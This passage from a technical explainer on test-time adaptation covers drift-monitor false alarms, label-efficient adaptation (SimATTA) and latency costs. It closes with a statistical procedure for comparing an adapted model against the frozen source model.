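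Overlapping forecasts break this condition. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts share 95 of the 96 values they are scored against. One unusual value then raises a long run of scores, which the monitor wrongly flags as a lasting change. Han and colleagues isolated the effect in simulations where nothing changed. The wealth crossed the threshold in two or three of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh values, in line with the guarantee, but in 58 or 59 when the values overlapped. Scoring only every 96th forecast restored the guarantee when the scoring rule stayed fixed. It also reduced false alarms when the adapter kept learning, but no proof covers that case.

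On real series such as electricity use and road traffic, the monitor raised an alarm in all 180 runs, though its guarantee allows about nine false alarms in that many. Some of the alarms may have been justified, because real series do change. The monitor also raised alarms on the frozen model's errors, so the problem occurs even without adaptation.

Adaptation caused two further difficulties. The adapter adjusted to a lasting change within one forecast length, so its errors soon looked normal, while the frozen model's errors still showed the change clearly. The response to an alarm, which included resetting part of the adapter, could also damage the forecasts. When the true values arrived after realistic delays, the adapter did worse than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons, covering three forecasting models and five series.

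These numbers come from forecasting with one main type of adapter, so they don't carry over directly to image classifiers, but the statistical problem is more general. Schirmer and colleagues' guarantee assumes independent examples, and neighbouring video frames are not independent. An unadapted model is useful here too, because changes to the adapter don't affect its errors.

### What a few labels buy

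Labels can be used to train a model as well as to check it. Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, propose having a person label a small number of images as the stream arrives. Their method, SimATTA, clusters the uncertain images and requests a label for one image from each new cluster, so that the labelled images cover the new data. It also trains on confident images, using the frozen source model's predictions as labels, which helps the network retain what it learned from the source domain.

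They started from a model trained on the photographs in PACS and adapted it to art, then cartoons, then sketches. The table shows the percent accuracy on each style as the model encountered it.

| Method | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 59.4 | 28.0 | 42.9 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 68.1 | 64.9 | 54.6 |
| TENT, 1 step per batch | 67.3 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| TENT, 10 steps per batch | 67.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 |
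| SimATTA, fewer than 300 labels | 76.9 | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| SimATTA, up to 500 labels | 77.9 | 76.0 | 76.3 |

SimATTA used fewer than 300 labels and gained 32 points over direct transfer on sketches, where TENT with ten steps lost 23. The comparison favours SimATTA because the other methods had no labels, but it does show how much labels can help. Gui and colleagues also prove that labelled target examples can lower an upper bound on the target error. Lowering this bound doesn't guarantee a lower error in every case, but the proof is consistent with the results.

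Labels chosen because they are the most useful for training are poor for measuring accuracy. SimATTA picks uncertain images, on which any model does worse than average, so accuracy computed from them would be misleadingly low. Checking whether adaptation helps requires labels for a separate random sample.

### What adaptation costs in time

Most comparisons let a method take as long as it needs, but a camera keeps producing images while the method runs. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) tested methods with batches arriving as fast as the unadapted model can process them. A method that is still busy when a batch arrives misses it, and the missed batch counts as wrong. They used ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with a 50-layer network and batches of 64 images.

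| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Batches processed (%) | Accuracy on those batches (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 38.7 | 100.0 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 41.1 | 97.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| TENT | 97.1 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 16.6 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 20.6 | 37.6 | 7.8 |

TENT more than doubled accuracy on the batches it processed, but it missed almost 60% of them and so did worse overall than direct transfer. In general, a method that processes a fraction α of the batches has to be more than 1/α times as accurate on those batches as direct transfer to do better overall. Re-estimating the statistics takes hardly any extra time and kept most of its advantage. At a quarter of the load, the methods ranked nearly the same as without time limits.

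Stopping adaptation early to save time can also reduce accuracy. When Sreeram and colleagues allowed one second of extra computing time and then froze the adapted model, TENT's accuracy dropped to 0.1% for the rest of the stream, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. They attribute this to normalisation statistics that had not yet settled when the model was frozen. A version of SHOT that keeps the source statistics stayed at 32.2%. A frozen adapted model therefore needs its own test before use.

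### A procedure for deciding

Labels on the examples where the two models disagree are the information that unlabelled data can't supply. Collecting some of them is usually much cheaper than labelling enough data to retrain the model. The following steps put the available effort there:

1. **Keep the source model running.** Store its predictions next to those of the adapted model. In the Tempora experiment this would add about 39 milliseconds per batch, and a random selection of batches is enough if time is short.
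2. **Measure how often the models disagree.** If they disagree on fewer examples than the smallest change in accuracy that matters, adaptation isn't worth its cost.
3. **Check the classes and the batches.** Count the source model's predicted classes, both overall and within single batches, and find out how the data were collected. If a few classes dominate, avoid methods that re-estimate statistics from each batch or push for balanced predictions. The adapted model's own counts are less useful here because a collapse would distort them.
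4. **Label a random sample of the disagreements.** Spread it over the whole period, since neighbouring frames of a video add little new information.
5. **Compare the errors in pairs.** Count the examples that only the adapted model gets right and those that only the source model gets right. Keep adapting only if the first number is clearly larger.
6. **Repeat the check as the stream goes on.** Entropy minimisation can help at first and do harm later, so an early gain may not last.

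The number of labels depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the two models disagree on 25% of the images. On 12% of all images only the adapted model is right, on 7% only the source model is right, and on the remaining 6% both are wrong in different ways. The true gain is then 12 − 7 = 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference with the usual 5% significance test, the sample size is approximately

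n = 7.84 · (v − m²) / m²

where m is the average difference per labelled image and v is the share of labelled images on which exactly one model is right. If the labelled images are a random sample of all the data, m = 0.05 and v = 0.19, so n is 588. If they come only from the disagreements, m = 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 and v = 0.19/0.25 = 0.76, so n is about 141. Testing the two models on separate random samples would take about 2,500 labels in total if their accuracies were 70% and 75%.

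In a typical sample of 141 disagreements, the adapted model alone would be right on about 68 and the source model alone on about 39. The estimated gain is 0.25 · (68 − 39)/141, or 5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 8.6 points.

Smaller differences take many more labels to detect. If only the adapted model were right on 10% of the images and only the source model on 9%, confirming the one-point gain would take about 3,700 labelled disagreements. With only 141, the result would probably be inconclusive, and direct transfer would be the safer choice. Anyone who uses the labels to choose between several methods or settings also needs a fresh sample for the final comparison, because the chosen option tends to score better on the labels used to choose it than on new ones.
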